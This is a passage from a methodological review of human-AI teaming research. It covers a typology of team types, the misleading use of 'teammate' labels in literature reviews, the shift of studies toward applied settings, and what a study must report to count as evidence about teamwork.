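Counting the members does not reveal how they work together. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, coded 54 studies from 53 papers using categories that psychologists had developed for human teams. They recorded how members depended on one another, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how information flowed. Grouping studies with the same combination of answers produced five main types. ("Equanimity" is their word for teams in which everyone has the same role.)

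| Type | Studies | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI makes a recommendation, then one person decides | Naming the dog breed in a photograph |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members do different jobs at the same time and share leadership | A drone crew with an AI navigator |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI do different jobs, respond to each other repeatedly and have a designated leader | Cooking in *Overcooked* |
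| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share leadership | Scoring goals together in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share leadership | Agreeing on answers in a quiz |

In an AI assistant team, information passes up to the person in charge. In ad hoc dependency teams and both types of equanimity team, anyone can communicate with anyone. The intensive-care teams with the adaptive ventilator are ad hoc dependency teams, as are the drone crews.

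Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. Their example is leadership. In *Rocket League*, either partner can take the initiative, so researchers might learn how a person and an AI decide who should lead at a given moment. That finding would be of little use to someone labelling photographs, who is always in charge.

This is persuasive for leadership, because one of the types has no leadership to share. It is less certain for other findings, since people might, for example, trust a reliable partner more than an unreliable one in all five types. Hughes and Habli compared descriptions of teams and did not test whether the same change has different effects in different types. One researcher did the coding, and the search required the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, so it would have missed many studies of human-autonomy teams.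 The proportions may therefore differ in the wider literature.

Hughes and Habli also point out that many of the studies do not fit the field's own definition. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023) requires members to have "unique and complementary capabilities" and to act as team members. Hughes and Habli calculate that applying such a definition strictly would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. The AI assistants would be excluded because they look like tools, and both equanimity types because their members have the same role. Excluding the assistants makes sense if nobody depends on them. But whether members have a role and depend on each other is a better test than whether they differ. Two footballers who can both play in midfield are still teammates, and a *Rocket League* player depends on a partner to be in the right place for a pass.

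None of the 54 studies involved negotiation, in which members start from opposing positions and have to reach agreement. This literature may therefore include almost nothing on conflict management between people and machines.

### A doctor with an adviser and a care team with a ventilator

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, examined what happens when reviewers rely on words such as "teammate" and "collaboration". They read 86 papers in full from a list of 419. Judged by title and abstract, 74 looked like direct evidence about people working with AI. After the full reading, they kept only 38 of these as direct evidence. Of the other 36, they classed 16 as useful for explaining an idea but not as direct evidence, and 12 as background or theory. For the remaining eight, they could not work out who had worked with whom. Four of the 12 papers that had looked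 marginal turned out to be direct evidence.

Shi and colleagues chose papers to cover a wide range of arrangements, so these figures are not rates for the whole field. The judgements were also difficult. One pair of coders agreed on the arrangement of people in nine of 16 papers and another pair in seven of 15, so a lead researcher made the final decisions. Still, the figures suggest that counting studies without reading them can mislead.

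Two medical studies illustrate the problem. In one, endoscopists watched videos of lesions with and without help from an AI. The study can show whether the AI made their judgements more accurate and whether they overruled it at the right times. Shi and colleagues found no evidence in it about coordination among clinicians, so it does not show whether doctors and nurses worked together better. In the other, Bienefeld and colleagues' study of intensive-care teams, observers recorded when someone used the ventilator's readings to challenge a colleague's diagnosis.

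A review of whether AI improves clinical teamwork should count the endoscopy study separately, because that study is about medical advice. If the reviewer grouped both studies under "human-AI teams in medicine" and both seemed encouraging, the review might report two favourable studies out of two. The intensive-care study doesn't fully answer the question either, because every team had the ventilator. The researchers could compare how better and worse teams used it, but not how the same kind of team would have worked without it.

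Researchers could use the endoscopy system to study teamwork if they changed who was in the room and what they could see. For example, if a nurse is assisting and the AI marks a suspicious area on a shared screen, the nurse can point it out when the doctor misses it, which is backup. The nurse cannot tell that the doctor has missed it if the mark appears only on the doctor's display, even though the software is just as accurate. Only 20 of the 86 papers made clear who could see the AI's output, so readers of most of the others could not tell whether this kind of backup was possible.

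Shi and colleagues reasonably reserve claims about coordination among people for studies with several people. But a study of one person and one machine can provide evidence about teamwork between those two. If a *Rocket League* player changes position because the AI is about to pass, the pair is coordinating.

Their results also give reason for caution about automated reviews. They gave two language models the titles and other brief details of the papers, with abstracts for fewer than half. Across four runs, the models classified 53 papers unanimously, but full reading led to a different classification for 17 of them. *AutoAnalysis* used agents to screen 15,495 records by title and abstract and then read the 2,403 that passed. Full reading could remove papers that did not belong, but it could not recover those the agents had wrongly rejected. The risk of wrong rejections may be smaller in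 *AutoAnalysis*, because abstracts usually make it clearer whether an experiment measured performance than who coordinated with whom.

### How far the research has left the laboratory

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 empirical studies published from 2015 to 2025 and describes a shift since 2020 from controlled testbeds towards applied and higher-stakes settings. If researchers now study more teams at work, later reviews should have more evidence on authority, long-term habits and the consequences of mistakes.

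The evidence for the shift is indirect. Kargarnovin and colleagues mapped the keywords of papers in their search results and found that terms such as "trust" and "healthcare" were more typical of recent years. Keywords can show that researchers have become more interested in hospitals, but not that they have run more studies there. The classification of individual studies has a similar limitation because it is based on the task setting or the intended use, so a study of students flying a simulated drone counts under aviation and defence. High-stakes subjects are also not new by this measure, since most of the articles published by 2020 already simulated military or emergency work. Gaming and entertainment still made up 19% of the 104 studies.

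Of the studies that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed, 24 focused mainly on performance and 15 on trust, but only 10 on team processes and 8 on communication. The reviewers did not formally assess the quality of individual studies, because the designs varied too much for a single scale. Their summary is therefore a better guide to what researchers have studied than to which findings are sound.

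Kargarnovin and colleagues also appear to interpret one study, in which people secretly played the AI teammates, very differently from Schmutz and colleagues. Schmutz and colleagues report that participants thought the AI had hindered shared understanding. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that participants with supposed AI teammates viewed them more positively and coordinated better. Both could be true if they describe different parts of the results, but a reviewer who sorts studies into "AI helps" and "AI hurts" could put this one in either group.

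### What advice studies leave out

The AI assistant is the largest of the five types, and nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had a similar form, in which the AI makes a recommendation and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Such experiments mostly test how people rely on a tool.

In studies where an AI makes recommendations to a person, few of the ten processes that Marks and colleagues describe can occur. The experimenter has already set the goal and the procedure, so the partners have little to plan. The AI usually gives its recommendation once, whatever the person does next, so there are no actions to time. The AI cannot detect that the person is struggling, and there is typically no third member to encourage or argue with. The person does judge whether the AI's output is sound, which resembles systems monitoring. But in a team, one member monitors a system on behalf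 of others who need the result, and in these studies no one else needs it.

Reliance still matters to teams. The drone's navigator, for example, has to decide when to believe the software's fuel estimate, and experiments on advice can help explain why people get such decisions wrong. However, we can't conclude from an average synergy of −0.23 that people and machines coordinate badly, or from an average augmentation of 0.64 that they coordinate well.

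The number of members does not determine whether a study involves teamwork between humans and AI. Of Hughes and Habli's 54 studies, 34 paired one person with one AI, and in at least ten of those the two had to respond to each other repeatedly. A group of five that receives one recommendation from an AI and votes on it may do plenty of teamwork, but only among the humans.

### What a study has to report

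To count as evidence on teamwork, a study must show that team members depended on one another and record at least one thing they did to organise their work. Most advice studies do not show this dependence, and many studies of trust or output do not record how members worked together.

Hughes and Habli offer a checklist covering the team's members, roles, leadership and communication. Shi and colleagues ask about authority, expertise, how long the relationship lasts, who can see what, and the stakes. The following list combines the most relevant of these items with a few based on the experiments.

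| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What each member knows or can do that the others cannot | Without this, readers cannot tell who depends on whom |
| Who sees the machine's output, and who can reply to it | Members cannot respond to information they never receive |
| Who can overrule whom | A silent member may agree, or may lack the authority to object |
| How long the team worked together, and whether it could review its work | A team that makes one decision has no later episode to plan for |
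| Which acts the researchers recorded, and who performed them | A total for the whole team can hide one member who has gone quiet |
| What the researchers compared the team with | If the machine's skill at the task also differed, its teamwork may not explain the result |
| Which machine they used, or whether a person played it | Readers can then judge whether its limits still apply |

Good reporting also lets reviewers decide which studies belong in the same average. Shi and colleagues propose that pooled studies should have comparable relations between the people, an identifiable process behind the claim, and outcomes at the same level, such as the individual or the team. For example, one study may measure whether a doctor trusts a diagnostic program, another whether nurses trust each other after the program arrives, and a third whether staff trust the hospital that bought it. All three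 can report "trust in human-AI teams", but their average would not measure any of these three kinds of trust.

Reviewers could then test Hughes and Habli's doubt instead of assuming it is right. They could compare how strongly one process, such as volunteering information, is linked to performance in pairs and in larger crews. If the link were about equally strong in both, at least that finding would carry over. If it appeared only in crews, perhaps because a pair has fewer people to keep informed, reviewers would have a reason not to pool the two.
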